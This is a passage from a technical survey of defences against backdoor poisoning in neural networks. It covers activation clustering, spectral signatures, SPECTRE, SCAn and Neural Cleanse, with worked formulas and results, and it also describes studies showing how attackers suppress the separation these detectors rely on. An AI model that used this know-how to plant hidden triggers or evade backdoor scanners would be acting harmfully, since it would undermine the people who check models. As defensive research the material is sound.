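The first rule is to retrain without the suspicious cluster and let the new network classify the images that were left out. Let $l$ be the number that get the label they came with, and $p$ the number that go to the most common other class. A score $l/p$ below 1 suggests poison. The new network read 90% of the excluded images as 9s and only 1% as 0s, for a score of about 0.01. With no poison in the class, 96% came back as 0s and the published score is 15.18. (The two clean figures don't quite fit together, since 96% leaves too little for any other class to bring the score below 20, but either value is far above 1.)

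Comparing the sizes of the clusters takes much less computation. The poisoned class split 85/15, almost exactly into genuine 0s and stamped 9s, while the clean class split 47/53. A defender who believes that an attacker could have poisoned at most, say, 20% of a class would flag any cluster with less than that share.

The last rule uses the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters describe the data. For each example, let $a$ be its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and $b$ its average distance to the other cluster. The score is

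$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

averaged over all examples. An example with $a = 2$ and $b = 8$ scores 0.75, and one with $a = 4$ and $b = 4.4$ scores 0.09. The poisoned 0s had a silhouette of 0.21 and the clean ones 0.08. Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15 for a defender with no clean data to calibrate on.

The 0s are an easy case. The table adds four harder classes, giving the value for the poisoned version of each class first and the clean version second.

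| Class | Score $l/p$ | Smaller cluster | Silhouette |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digit 0 | 0.01 / 15.18 | 15% / 47% | 0.21 / 0.08 |
| Digit 2 | 0.01 / 8.35 | 15% / 43% | 0.10 / 0.08 |
| Digit 4 | 0 / 15.47 | 15% / 30% | 0.22 / 0.09 |
| Speed-limit signs | 0.13 / 3.54 | 15% / 37% | 0.13 / 0.11 |
| Warning signs | 0 / 5.83 | 29% / 45% | 0.09 / 0.09 |

In the full comparison, only retraining correctly separated the poisoned classes from the clean ones across all ten. No limit on cluster size reliably separates the poisoned warning signs, at 29%, from the clean 4s, at 30%. Silhouette scores work even less well, because two poisoned classes scored 0.10 and 0.09 while three clean ones scored 0.11, so any threshold misclassifies at least one class. The warning signs scored 0.09 both with and without poison, although Chen and colleagues say that a poisoned class always scored higher than the same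 class without poison.

The retraining rule also takes the most computation. A dataset with 43 classes has 86 clusters, and few people will train 86 networks. A sensible compromise is to rank the clusters by size and silhouette and retrain only for the most suspicious. Looking at the images also helps. Chen and colleagues tiled thumbnails from one cluster labelled "speed limit" into a mosaic, which showed stop signs with a note stuck on them.

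### Detection and repair

With 10% of each MNIST class poisoned, clustering the activations separated poisoned from genuine images with 99.97% accuracy. Clustering the raw pixels was only 58.6% accurate, while flagging nothing would have scored 90%. The activations therefore contain a difference that k-means couldn't find in the pixels. Clustering activations was 100% accurate on US road signs and on film reviews; the trigger in the reviews was a made-up signature at the end of the text.

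The poisoned share of the target class was high in these tests, between 10% and 33%. On the road signs, Chen and colleagues could not plant a working backdoor by poisoning 10% or less, so they could not test weaker attacks there.

Once the defender has found the poisoned examples, they can delete them and retrain the network from scratch. Chen and colleagues propose a quicker repair, in which the defender gives each poisoned example the label of its source class, identified using the retraining rule, and continues training the existing network on the relabelled examples. On MNIST with 33% poison, this converged after 14 epochs (passes through the data), compared with 80 for training from scratch. Each of the 14 passes also took less computation, because it covered only the relabelled examples. Error on a mixture of clean and stamped test images fell from 31–35% per class to at most 1.6%.

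### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, start from the same activations but don't cluster them. For each class, they find the direction in which the activations vary most and remove the examples that lie furthest out along it.

Let $R(x_i)$ be the activations of example $i$ at a late layer and $\hat R$ their average over the class. The defender subtracts the average from every example, puts the results in a matrix, and computes its top right singular vector $v$, which is the direction of greatest variation. Each example gets the outlier score

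$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \hat R)\cdot v\big)^2.$$

If the defender thinks that at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the class is poisoned, they delete the fraction $1.5\varepsilon$ of its examples with the highest scores and train a new network on the rest.

This works only if the poison itself produces the greatest variation. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the average activations of the poisoned and the clean examples. Pick any direction $u$ of length 1, and let $s_c^2$ and $s_p^2$ be the variances of the clean and the poisoned examples along it, each measured around the group's own average. The variance of the whole class along $u$ is then

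$$(1-\varepsilon)\,s_c^2 + \varepsilon\,s_p^2 + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)(u\cdot\Delta)^2.$$

The last term is the poison's contribution, and it shrinks as $\varepsilon$ does. Suppose the two averages are 5 units apart, and the variance within each group is 1 in its widest direction and 0.2 along the line between the averages. With 10% poison, the variance along that line is 0.2 + 0.09 × 25 = 2.45, so $v$ points roughly from the clean examples to the poisoned ones. With 1% poison, it is 0.2 + 0.0099 × 25 ≈ 0.45. This is less than 1, so $v$ points roughly along the widest direction within the groups instead, and the defender deletes unusual but clean images.

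Tran and colleagues prove that the method succeeds whenever

$$\lVert\Delta\rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on the variance within either group in any direction. Success here means that some cut-off on the distance along $v$ misplaces less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of each group. With 10% poison, the averages must be 7.7 standard deviations apart, and with 1% they must be 24.5 apart. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Tran and colleagues did not try to find the smallest constant.

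They tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images in each of ten classes, using triggers as small as one pixel. With 250 or 500 poisoned images in one class, most backdoors succeeded more than 90% of the time. After removal and retraining, the success rate was at most 8.3%. That rate was for a backdoor with "cat" as its target label, and a network trained on clean data gave the same label to 8.0% of the same triggered images. Removal was least complete for the weakest backdoor, which had a success rate of 74.2% before removal and still had 57 of its 250 poisoned images in the training set afterwards.

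### What each method takes for granted

Spectral signatures need the same access as activation clustering and also require no trusted examples. Activation clustering relies on the examples forming two compact groups, with the poisoned examples in the smaller one, while spectral signatures rely on the poisoned examples lying far out in one direction, even if the groups overlap in all the others.

Activation clustering can identify a class as unpoisoned. Guo and colleagues point out in their 2021 survey that the spectral signatures method instead deletes the top-scoring examples from every class, whether or not anyone has tampered with it. On CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon$ at 10%, that means deleting roughly 7,500 images to remove 500 poisoned ones. Tran and colleagues' networks lost no noticeable accuracy, but a defender with small classes may not have that many images to spare.

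Underneath, the two methods share the assumption that poisoned and clean examples of a class separate inside the network. Researchers call this latent separability.

We have good reason to expect poisoned images to cluster separately when the trigger is universal. In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) poisoned a German traffic-sign dataset with 200 triggered images from a single class, 0.5% of the data. The trigger then worked on 54.6% of images from all classes and on 98.7% of images that belonged to no class. The network had evidently learned to recognise the trigger separately from the sign, so triggered images have activations that mostly reflect the trigger.

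### Low poison rates, faint triggers and mixed classes

Two experiments detected poison in classes that contained several kinds of thing, even though k-means might split such a class by kind instead. Chen and colleagues merged 7s, 8s and 9s into one class and poisoned it with three other digits, and the clusters were still 99.9% accurate. Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into "pets" and removed every poisoned image from that class. Chen and colleagues' explanation is that a network that isn't trained to distinguish 7s from 8s doesn't learn to keep them far apart, whereas it must keep the source and target classes apart to classify them correctly. This is convincing for classes merged before training, but both experiments put a strong backdoor in the merged class, so they don't show how often a clean mixed class raises a false alarm.

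Low poison rates are a more serious problem. In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) poisoned the "deer" class of CIFAR-10 with truck images containing a one-pixel trigger, applied each filter, retrained, and measured how often the trigger still worked.

| Poisoned images | No filter | Spectral signatures | Clustering | SPECTRE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
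| 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 0.1% |
| 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 84.2% | 0.0% |

In the bottom row, the two older filters made the attack stronger because they removed genuine deer images and left the poisoned ones. This increased the proportion of poisoned images in the class.

The middle row is hard to reconcile with Tran and colleagues' results, in which spectral signatures removed most of the poison with 250 poisoned images, on the same dataset and a very similar network. The differences between the two tests, such as the choice of classes and pixel, look minor. So at about 5% poison, the outcome seems to depend on details a defender can't see.

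The comparison is somewhat unfair to activation clustering. Hayase and colleagues told the method which cluster to use, but then deleted a fixed number of examples from it at random, whereas Chen and colleagues would have removed the whole cluster. If that cluster also held many genuine deer, much of the poison would survive. The result does show that the clusters were mixed. Guo and colleagues also report that k-means often fails to separate poison on CIFAR-10 when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel, though it separates the poison perfectly when the trigger is easy to see. They describe a later method that replaces k-means with a mixture of bell-shaped distributions and chooses the number of clusters automatically. It then blurs the images in each cluster, which wipes out a one-pixel trigger, so the network assigns the poisoned images to their true class. The method caught between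 96.2% and 98.9% of the poison with these triggers, but blurring would not remove a sticker.

Some attackers poison images that already belong to the target class, so every label is correct. Spectral signatures removed all 250 such images in two of Hayase and colleagues' three versions of the attack and 47 in the third. With 125 poisoned images, they removed at most 28 in any version. The retraining rule should also fail, even with perfect clusters, because it detects poison by checking whether the retrained model assigns the images to a different source class, and these images came from the target class.

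### Attackers who remove the separation

Chen and colleagues considered whether an attacker could get round their method. Because the attacker does not choose the network's design or training settings, the poison would have to imitate the target class's activations under every choice the defender might make. They saw no obvious way to do this, but called for more work.

That threat model excludes attackers who control training. In *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, Tan and Shokri (2019) trained models to remove the separation. After either filter, the attack success rate was still over 96% for a VGG network on CIFAR-10 and between 74% and 97% in the other settings. A defender who receives a finished network together with its training data should therefore screen the data using activations from a freshly trained network, not the supplied one.

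That precaution doesn't work against every attacker. In *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) confirmed that the separation appears under a wide range of earlier attacks, but found that attackers who control only the data can also suppress it. Chen and colleagues' argument from the threat model therefore no longer holds. A clean result is decent evidence that nobody has used an ordinary sticker attack at a high poison rate, but much weaker evidence that nobody has used an attack designed to suppress the separation.

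Filtering training data cannot find a trigger that nobody planted. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, searched 56 normally trained models from the internet and found 315 patterns that worked like backdoors. One was a patch covering 0.9% of the image, which made a model give the same label to 93.8% of ImageNet's validation images.

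### SPECTRE and SCAn

SPECTRE fixes the weakness of spectral signatures at low poison rates. Hayase and colleagues found that poisoned examples usually stand out in a direction where genuine examples vary little, so a search along the direction of greatest variation misses them. They therefore whiten the activations, rescaling them until the genuine examples vary equally in every direction.

Suppose genuine deer images have activations with a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, and 125 poisoned images among 5,000 labelled deer are shifted 6 units along the second. The variance is 100 along the first direction and about 1.9 along the second, so the spectral signatures method uses the first direction and misses the poisoned images. Whitening reduces the variance along the first direction to 1, so the second direction then has the largest variance.

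The defender has to estimate the variation of the genuine examples from data that includes the poison. An ordinary estimate would count the poison as natural variation and scale it away too. *SPECTRE* uses robust estimators, which stay accurate when a small share of the data is corrupt. It removed 124 of 125 poisoned images, compared with 51 when using ordinary estimates and none without whitening. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) constructs theoretical cases in which filtering without robust whitening never lowers the share of poison.

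Robust estimation needs far more examples than a class usually has, so SPECTRE first reduces the activations to $k$ dimensions, and its performance depends heavily on $k$. With $k$ fixed at 20, it removed 76.5% of the poison on average but none in the worst case. Hayase and colleagues instead choose the $k$ that makes the remaining outliers stand out most, which raised the average to 98.2% and the worst case to 87.1%. The same measure also identified the target label in every attack with a success rate above 33%. The defender still has to estimate how much poison there is.

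*Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023), which tested SPECTRE independently, found that it did well in some cases but could not separate poisoned from clean examples on CIFAR-10, and concluded that it was unreliable across datasets. Distillation compresses a training set into a few synthetic images, which may leave too little data for robust estimates, so the result is weaker evidence about ordinary training sets.

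SCAn, from Tang and colleagues, deals with source-specific triggers, whose activations depend on the object as well as the trigger and so blend in with the target class. It treats the activations of an image as the sum of an identity, which every image of the class shares, and a variation such as lighting or pose:

$$r = \mu_t + e.$$

SCAn assumes that the variation $e$ follows the same distribution in every class, and learns that distribution from a small clean set. For each class it then asks whether the examples look more like one group with that spread or two groups with different identities, and calculates

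$$J_t = 2\log\frac{P(\text{examples}\mid\text{two groups})}{P(\text{examples}\mid\text{one group})}.$$

Two groups nearly always fit better than one, even in a clean class, so SCAn compares each $J_t$ with the median over all classes. It flags a class if its $J_t$ is more than about 7.4 scaled median absolute deviations from that median.

Tang and colleagues compared it with their own version of activation clustering on 1,376 backdoored traffic-sign networks and 320 backdoored CIFAR-10 networks for each kind of trigger. The table shows the share of clean classes that each method wrongly flagged when its threshold caught 95% of the poisoned classes.

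| Data | Trigger | Activation clustering | SCAn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic signs | Universal | 0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | Source-specific | 77.5% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Universal | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Source-specific | 21.1% | 0% |

Activation clustering was as good as its successor at detecting a sticker trigger that works on any input. Tang and colleagues dismiss spectral signatures as a special case of activation clustering and report no results for them, but the single-pixel tests above show that the two methods can behave very differently.

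Unlike the older methods, whose main attraction is that they need no trusted data, SCAn needs a small set of clean images. A set 0.3% the size of the dataset was enough, and SCAn still worked when up to 17% of the images in the supposedly clean set carried triggers. With a 1% clean set, it began to miss poisoned classes when the attacker planted eight or more triggers with different targets. Its central assumption is that images vary in similar ways within each class, which fits faces and road signs better than datasets with classes as different as dogs and ships. SCAn also relies on a median over classes, which means little when a network has only three.

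### Use in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still build on the two original methods. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) adapts spectral signatures to models that process program code, where attacks succeeded every time with only 1% of the data poisoned. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) applies spectral signatures to federated learning, in which many parties train a shared model without pooling their data. It omits the square from the outlier score and flags only examples that score far above the average. The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, so poisoned examples could equally score far below the average, and the method would miss them unless the square is restored.

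*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) combines the two methods for medical images. It converts the outlier scores to percentiles within each class, because raw scores are not comparable between classes, and flags an example only if it scores in the top tenth and falls in a suspicious cluster. Requiring both can reduce false alarms but can never find more poison than either method alone. The paper also adds a guard, set to 0.35 by default, because k-means otherwise reports a suspicious minority in every clean class, and warns that some false positives remain. The guard appears to be a limit on the size of the smaller cluster. If so, two of Chen and colleagues' clean classes would still look suspicious, because the 4s and the merged class of 7s, 8s and 9s both split 30/70.

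New attacks are also routinely tested against both filters, and the results can depend on the make-up of the test set. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026), which studies spiking networks that process streams of timed events, kept all 592 poisoned examples of one class but only 3,000 of the clean ones. This raised the poison rate in the filters' input from 10% to 16.5%, which should make detection easier. The paper still reports only one positive detection result across all the defences it tested. Its trigger lies in the timing of events rather than in a visible patch, so this result is weak evidence about how well the filters detect stickers.

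## Neural Cleanse: reconstructing a trigger from the model

A company that downloads a finished network has no training examples to cluster and, before deployment, no suspicious inputs to examine. Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019, was the first widely used method for this situation. It tries to build a trigger for each label. If one label needs a much smaller trigger than the rest, Neural Cleanse reports a backdoor for that label, and the trigger it built shows roughly what the attacker used.

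### Searching for the smallest trigger

The search relies on the backdoor being a shortcut to the target label. In a network with the flower backdoor, a pattern the size of the flower is enough to make the network label every sign a "speed limit", while in a clean network a pattern with that effect usually has to cover much of the image.

A candidate trigger has two parts. The pattern $\Delta$ gives a colour for every pixel, and the mask $m$ gives every pixel a number between 0 and 1 for how opaque the pattern is there. Applying both to an image $x$ produces

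$$A(x,m,\Delta)_{i,j,c} = (1-m_{i,j})\,x_{i,j,c} + m_{i,j}\,\Delta_{i,j,c},$$

where $i$ and $j$ are the pixel's position and $c$ is the colour channel. A mask value of 1 replaces the pixel completely, 0 leaves it alone, and 0.25 mixes in a quarter of the pattern. A real sticker needs only zeros and ones. The values in between let the search change the mask in small steps, following the gradient. (Words have no such in-between values, which is one reason language models need different scanners.)

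For each label $y_t$, Neural Cleanse then solves

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\; \ell\big(y_t, f(A(x,m,\Delta))\big) + \lambda\,|m| \qquad \text{for } x \in X,$$

where $f$ is the network, $X$ is the set of clean images and $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss, which is low when the network confidently gives the label $y_t$. The second term is the L1 penalty. It adds up all the mask values, so a solid 4 × 4 sticker has a size of 16. Without it, the search could paint over the whole image. Because every bit of opacity adds to the penalty, the search also removes pixels that contribute little, which leaves a compact trigger.

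The weight $\lambda$ balances the two terms. The program adjusts it during the search so that the trigger still makes the model assign the label to more than 99% of the clean images. Wang and colleagues found that detection did not depend much on this percentage and that held-out test images worked about as well as training images.

### The anomaly index

The defender now has one mask size per label and needs to decide whether the smallest is suspiciously small. Neural Cleanse uses the median absolute deviation (MAD), as Beatrix does for its activation ranges. If $s_t$ is the mask size for label $t$, the anomaly index is

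$$\frac{|s_t - \mathrm{median}(s)|}{1.4826 \times \mathrm{MAD}}.$$

The constant makes the denominator match the standard deviation when the sizes follow a bell curve. Neural Cleanse flags a label if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median, because an unusually large mask only means that the label is hard to reach.

Suppose a network has ten labels with mask sizes of 12, 60, 64, 66, 70, 72, 75, 78, 80 and 90. The median size is 71. The distances from this median are 59, 11, 7, 5, 1, 1, 4, 7, 9 and 19, and the median distance is 7. The first label has an index of 59/(1.4826 × 7), or about 5.7, far above the threshold. The next smallest mask, at 60, has an index of only 1.1.

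The median matters here because a backdoor distorts the average and standard deviation. The ten mask sizes average 66.7, and their standard deviation is 20, mostly because of the one small mask. The infected label is therefore only 2.7 standard deviations from the average.

The published code includes an example, a backdoored network for German traffic signs. Wang and colleagues report that it has a median mask size of 64.5, a MAD of 13.2 and an anomaly index of 3.65. The program flags only label 33, whose mask size is 16.1. The printed MAD already includes the constant 1.4826, so the anomaly index can be checked without multiplying by it again.

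### The 2019 tests

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks. They poisoned four themselves, using a white square in the corner that covered about 1% of the image. These networks recognised handwritten digits, German traffic signs and two sets of faces, YouTube Face and PubFig. The other two were face-recognition networks that Liu and colleagues had altered after training, with triggers covering 7% of the image. All six had an anomaly index above 3, while their clean counterparts were all below 2.

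Identifying the infected label was slightly harder. The method flagged only the infected label in four of the networks. It also flagged one uninfected label in one of the altered networks and 23 on YouTube Face, which has 1,283 labels.

If mask sizes followed a bell curve, about 2.3% of uninfected labels would fall below the threshold, or roughly 29 out of 1,282, so chance could account for a number like 23. By the same calculation, about one in five clean ten-label networks would have at least one label flagged. But the clean version of the YouTube Face network had no labels beyond the threshold, so the bell curve is at best a rough guide. Wang and colleagues see little harm in the extra labels, because they are easier to reach than the others and repairing them lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

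The reconstructed triggers were smaller than the real ones, sometimes by a lot.

| Network | True trigger size | Reconstructed size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits | 16 | 12.0 |
| German traffic signs | 16 | 14.7 |
| YouTube Face | 25 | 22.8 |
| PubFig | 576 | 171.1 |
| Altered face network, square trigger | 3,481 | 311.2 |
| Altered face network, watermark trigger | 3,598 | 574.2 |

In the first four networks, the reconstruction appeared in the same place as the real trigger and looked roughly like it. The reconstruction is expected to be somewhat smaller than the real trigger, because the network may not have learned the trigger's exact shape and the penalty removes pixels that aren't needed to produce the target label. In the two altered networks, the reconstruction appeared in a different place and looked different. The attack of Liu and colleagues ties the target label to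 a few internal units, which many patterns can activate. Neural Cleanse finds the smallest of these patterns, which may not resemble the attacker's trigger.

Running one search per label is slow when there are many labels. YouTube Face took 14.6 seconds per label and 5.2 hours in total, and a full analysis of the larger face networks could take 17 days. Wang and colleagues noticed that the search finds an approximate trigger within the first few steps and then only refines it. They therefore stopped every search early, then finished the searches only for the 100 labels with the smallest masks and another 100 chosen at random to estimate the normal spread. This cut the time for YouTube Face to 1.3 hours. The index barely changed, from 3.91 to 3.92, and the number of wrongly flagged labels fell from 23 to 9.

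### Filtering, pruning and retraining

The reconstructed trigger is also useful after detection. When Wang and colleagues compared clean images with images carrying the reconstruction, they found that 1% of the units in the second-to-last layer were enough to produce the target label. Those units were far more active when the real trigger was present, even in the networks where the reconstruction looked nothing like the real trigger.

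The quickest use is a filter that rejects any incoming image for which the average activation of those units is too high. With the threshold set to reject 5% of clean images, the filter missed fewer than 1.63% of triggered images on the four poisoned networks, but 4.3% and 28.5% on the two altered networks. The defender can use the filter to keep a network in service while preparing a permanent repair.

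One such repair is pruning, which sets the output of suspicious units to zero, starting with those that respond most strongly to the reconstructed trigger and stopping once that trigger no longer works. On traffic signs, pruning 30% of the units in the second-to-last layer brought the attack success rate to nearly zero and lowered accuracy by 5.06 percentage points. On YouTube Face, that layer has only 160 units, many of which serve both normal classification and the backdoor, and accuracy fell from 97.55% to 81.4%. Pruning the last convolutional layer instead worked better on all four poisoned networks, with attack success below 1% and less than 0.8 points of accuracy lost. Pruning did not work on the altered network with the square trigger. Pruning 30% of its units cut the reconstructed trigger's success rate to 10.1%, but the real trigger still worked 87.3% of the time, so a defender who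 tested only the reconstruction would have thought the network was nearly repaired.

Retraining gave better results. Wang and colleagues took 10% of the original training data, or all of it for the small PubFig set. They added the reconstructed trigger to a fifth of those images, kept the correct labels, and trained the network for one pass. They also tried the same retraining with clean images only.

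| Network | Attack success before | After retraining with the reconstruction | After retraining on clean images only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits | 99.90% | 0.57% | 93.37% |
| German traffic signs | 97.40% | 0.14% | 95.69% |
| YouTube Face | 97.20% | 6.70% | 95.10% |
| PubFig | 97.03% | 6.09% | 93.30% |
| Altered face network, square | 99.90% | 3.70% | 10.91% |
| Altered face network, watermark | 97.60% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

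Accuracy fell most on traffic signs, by 3.6 percentage points. The two altered networks became more accurate because retraining also undid some of the attack's damage.

In a later test, the repair was much less reliable with fewer images. Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison*, gave the defender clean data equal to between 1% and 5% of the training set and allowed accuracy to fall by at most two points. With 5%, an ordinary patch trigger still succeeded 10% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 62% of the time on ImageNet after repair with Neural Cleanse. Retraining on the same clean images with weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, left success rates of 9% and 10%. The reconstruction was therefore no help on CIFAR-10 and seems to have made things worse on ImageNet. Each repair was run only once, so the one-point difference on CIFAR-10 means little, but the difference on ImageNet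 is large. Lukas and Kerschbaum attribute the failures to reconstructions that are too unlike the real trigger.

### Large triggers and several backdoors

Neural Cleanse compares the infected label with all the others, so an attacker can evade detection by making the trigger larger or by infecting more labels, both of which Wang and colleagues tried.

On traffic signs, the Neural Cleanse paper tested white squares covering from 1.6% to 25% of the image. Detection failed once the square was larger than 14 × 14 pixels, or about 19% of the image. The limit was 18% for handwritten digits and 39% for YouTube Face. The paper attributes the difference to the number of labels. A pattern that makes a network classify the faces of 1,282 other people as one person has to be large even in a clean network, so a fairly large trigger still looks small by comparison. Triggers of this size are also easier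 for people to see, but that helps only if someone inspects the images.

The digit, traffic-sign and PubFig networks could each learn a separate trigger for every label without losing accuracy. As more labels become infected, small masks become normal and the median mask size falls, so infected labels stand out less. Neural Cleanse could detect up to three infected labels out of ten for digits, 24 of 65 for PubFig and 375 of 1,283 for YouTube Face. Detection became very difficult on the traffic-sign network when more than eight of its 43 labels were infected.

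Only the comparison failed in these cases. The searches still found the correct trigger for every infected label, and a defender who looked at the reconstructions would have seen small, solid squares. A defender could also skip detection and retrain the network against the reconstructions for all labels. When Wang and colleagues did this on a traffic-sign network with every label infected, average attack success fell to 2.83%.

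When several triggers target the same label, each search returns only one. In a test with nine triggers, each a white square in a different position, one round of detection and retraining removed one trigger. Three rounds reduced the attack success rate of all nine to below 5%.

Source-specific triggers require a separate search for each pair of source and target labels, because a trigger that works only on stop signs does not send every image to the target label. This multiplies the work by the number of labels. Wang and colleagues tried the pairwise search on handwritten digits with a single infected pair and found the backdoor. The result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the search would work on networks with hundreds of labels.

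### Two classes, deep networks and natural triggers

Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) reported the most damaging results in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, from tests that should have been easy for Neural Cleanse. They made no attempt to evade it and used small fixed triggers that covered 3.5% of the image and worked on any input, which is exactly the kind Neural Cleanse was designed to find.

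They first proved that the anomaly index is useless for a network with two classes. Let the mask sizes be $t_1 < t_2$. The median lies halfway between them, so both sizes are $(t_2-t_1)/2$ away from it, and the MAD is the same number. The index is therefore

$$\frac{(t_2-t_1)/2}{1.4826 \times (t_2-t_1)/2} = \frac{1}{1.4826} \approx 0.67,$$

whatever the sizes are. A network that separates tumours from healthy tissue, or faces from non-faces, will always pass.

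The index is not much more reliable with three classes. It can detect a backdoor, but its value depends on how close together the other two masks happen to be. For example, mask sizes of 60, 66 and 67 have a median of 66, distances from the median of 6, 0 and 1, and a MAD of 1. The smallest mask then has an index of 4.0, although it is only about a tenth smaller than the others. The three-class road-sign network of Gu and colleagues would have this problem.

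Qiu and colleagues then trained one clean and one backdoored network for each of eight combinations of architecture and dataset. The architectures were VGG19, with 19 layers, and three others with 101 to 152 layers. The datasets were CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. Neural Cleanse classified both networks correctly only for VGG19 on CIFAR-10. For VGG19 and ResNet101 on traffic signs, it flagged both networks as backdoored. In the other five cases, it flagged neither. It was therefore correct for nine of the 16 networks, about what random guessing would achieve.

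With only one network of each kind, any single result could be due to chance, but the trend with depth is more convincing. In deeper networks, the index differed less between clean and backdoored versions, and the reconstructed triggers looked less like the planted square and more like objects of the target class. Qiu and colleagues still considered Neural Cleanse the most robust of the three model-level detectors they examined.

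Lukas and Kerschbaum similarly found that Neural Cleanse, run on CIFAR-10, produced a highly effective trigger for a class that nobody had infected. The trigger resembled an airplane, so it was fairly reasonable for the network to label the images "airplane". A clean class can have a small trigger made of its own natural features, just as Tao and colleagues found small patches that controlled normally trained networks.

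A clean class with an unusually small natural trigger can raise a false alarm, and if many classes have fairly small natural triggers, a planted one no longer stands out. Suppose the infected label in the earlier example keeps its mask size of 12, but the other nine labels have sizes of 14, 20, 26, 30, 34, 40, 45, 50 and 60. The median is then 32 and the MAD is 12.5, so the infected label's index falls from 5.7 to 1.1.

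The search can also find a natural trigger for the infected label instead of the planted one. Many patterns send nearly all images to that label, so a search that has found one is unlikely to move on to the planted trigger, even if the planted trigger is smaller. Lukas and Kerschbaum consider this the main reason Neural Cleanse misses ordinary patches.

To fix this, they first repair the suspect network with a small set of clean images, which should remove any backdoor but keep the rest of its behaviour. They then search for a trigger that produces the target label in the original network while the repaired one still gives the correct label. A picture of an airplane would make both networks misclassify the image, so the search rejects it. The suspicion score is the difference between how often the trigger produces the target label in the original network and how often the repaired network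 still classifies the triggered images correctly. The score doesn't depend on the spread of the other labels, and it works for two classes. The printed algorithm subtracts the second rate from the first and treats a high result as suspicious. But a planted trigger that met both aims perfectly would then score zero, so anyone rebuilding the method should check the published code.

The repaired method detected patch backdoors better than Neural Cleanse for every number of poisoned images tested. On CIFAR-10 with 20 poisoned images, however, its AUROC over clean and backdoored networks was only 0.80, even though the attack succeeded 99% of the time. On ImageNet with 4,000 poisoned images, the AUROC was 0.96. Lukas and Kerschbaum conclude that backdoors are easier to detect in larger models trained on larger datasets. This seems to contradict the results for deep networks, but the two studies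 changed different things. Qiu and colleagues made the networks deeper and kept the datasets small, while Lukas and Kerschbaum used ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and much more varied images.

*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) deals with natural triggers more directly. Its method uses a few clean images to identify the features that belong to a class, and adds a term to the detector's objective that steers the search towards directions unrelated to those features. Since the rest of the detector stays the same, a defender can add the method to Neural Cleanse or to many of its successors.

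Wang and colleagues write on their code page that they have seen several cases where an incorrect configuration led to poor detection, and they offer to help anyone whose results are far from the published ones. The settings include the learning rate, the number of steps and the starting value of $\lambda$. Incorrect settings could plausibly explain the bad results on the deep networks, since the original tests used networks with at most 16 layers and a longer search might have found the planted square. With two classes, the formula itself fails, so changing the configuration can't help.

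The reply also leaves the defender with a practical difficulty, because a badly configured search gives the same result as a clean network. Lukas and Kerschbaum tuned every defence in their study by planting a known trigger in a network of their own and choosing the settings that dealt with it best. A defender can check the settings of Neural Cleanse in the same way. A clean verdict is not reliable until the method has found a backdoor that the defender planted in a network of the same design.

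### Searching in feature space

Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is a fixed group of pixels. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022), by a different team, Wang, Mei and colleagues, introduced FeatureRE. This method moves most of the search from the image to the activations so that it can also find triggers that warp an image or change its style.

A universal trigger works whatever else the image contains, so some activations inside the network must produce the target label regardless of the values of the others. If the defender could find those activations and copy them into the activations of any clean image, the label should change.

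FeatureRE splits the network in two at the last convolutional layer. The first part, $A$, turns an image into activations, and the second part, $B$, turns activations into a label. A mask $m$ selects some of the activations. In place of a fixed sticker, a small image-editing network $F$ can change each picture differently. The method solves

$$\min_{F,m}\; \ell\big(B((1-m)\odot a + m\odot t),\, y_t\big), \qquad t = \mathrm{mean}\big(m\odot A(F(X))\big),$$

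where $a$ holds the activations of a clean image and $\odot$ multiplies element by element. So $t$ is the average of the selected activations over all the edited images, and the search looks for edits whose average effect, pasted into any clean image's activations, produces the label $y_t$. Three constraints keep it from finding trivial answers. The edited images must look like the originals, the selected activations must be nearly the same for all of them, and the mask may cover only about 5% of the activations.

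FeatureRE reports a backdoor if the pasted activations change more than 80% of the labels. It judges each label separately, without comparing mask sizes, so it can in principle handle two-class networks.

With ten clean images per class, FeatureRE classified an average of 93% of networks correctly across six combinations of dataset and attack. It brought little improvement for patch triggers. On CIFAR-10 with an ordinary patch, it caught all 20 backdoored networks and raised one false alarm among 20 clean ones, while K-Arm, an earlier method that searches for pixel triggers, made no mistakes. FeatureRE did better than K-Arm on other kinds of trigger, such as image filters, where it classified 93% of networks correctly and K-Arm judged every network clean.

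Reversing the sign of the activations selected by the mask is also a simple way to repair the network. Across three attacks, none of which used a sticker as the trigger, this cut the average attack success rate from 96.76% to 0.26% with almost no loss of accuracy. Training a network to evade FeatureRE reduced FeatureRE's detection accuracy to 65%, but it also reduced the network's accuracy on clean images from 94% to 87%.

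### Model scanners from 2025 and 2026

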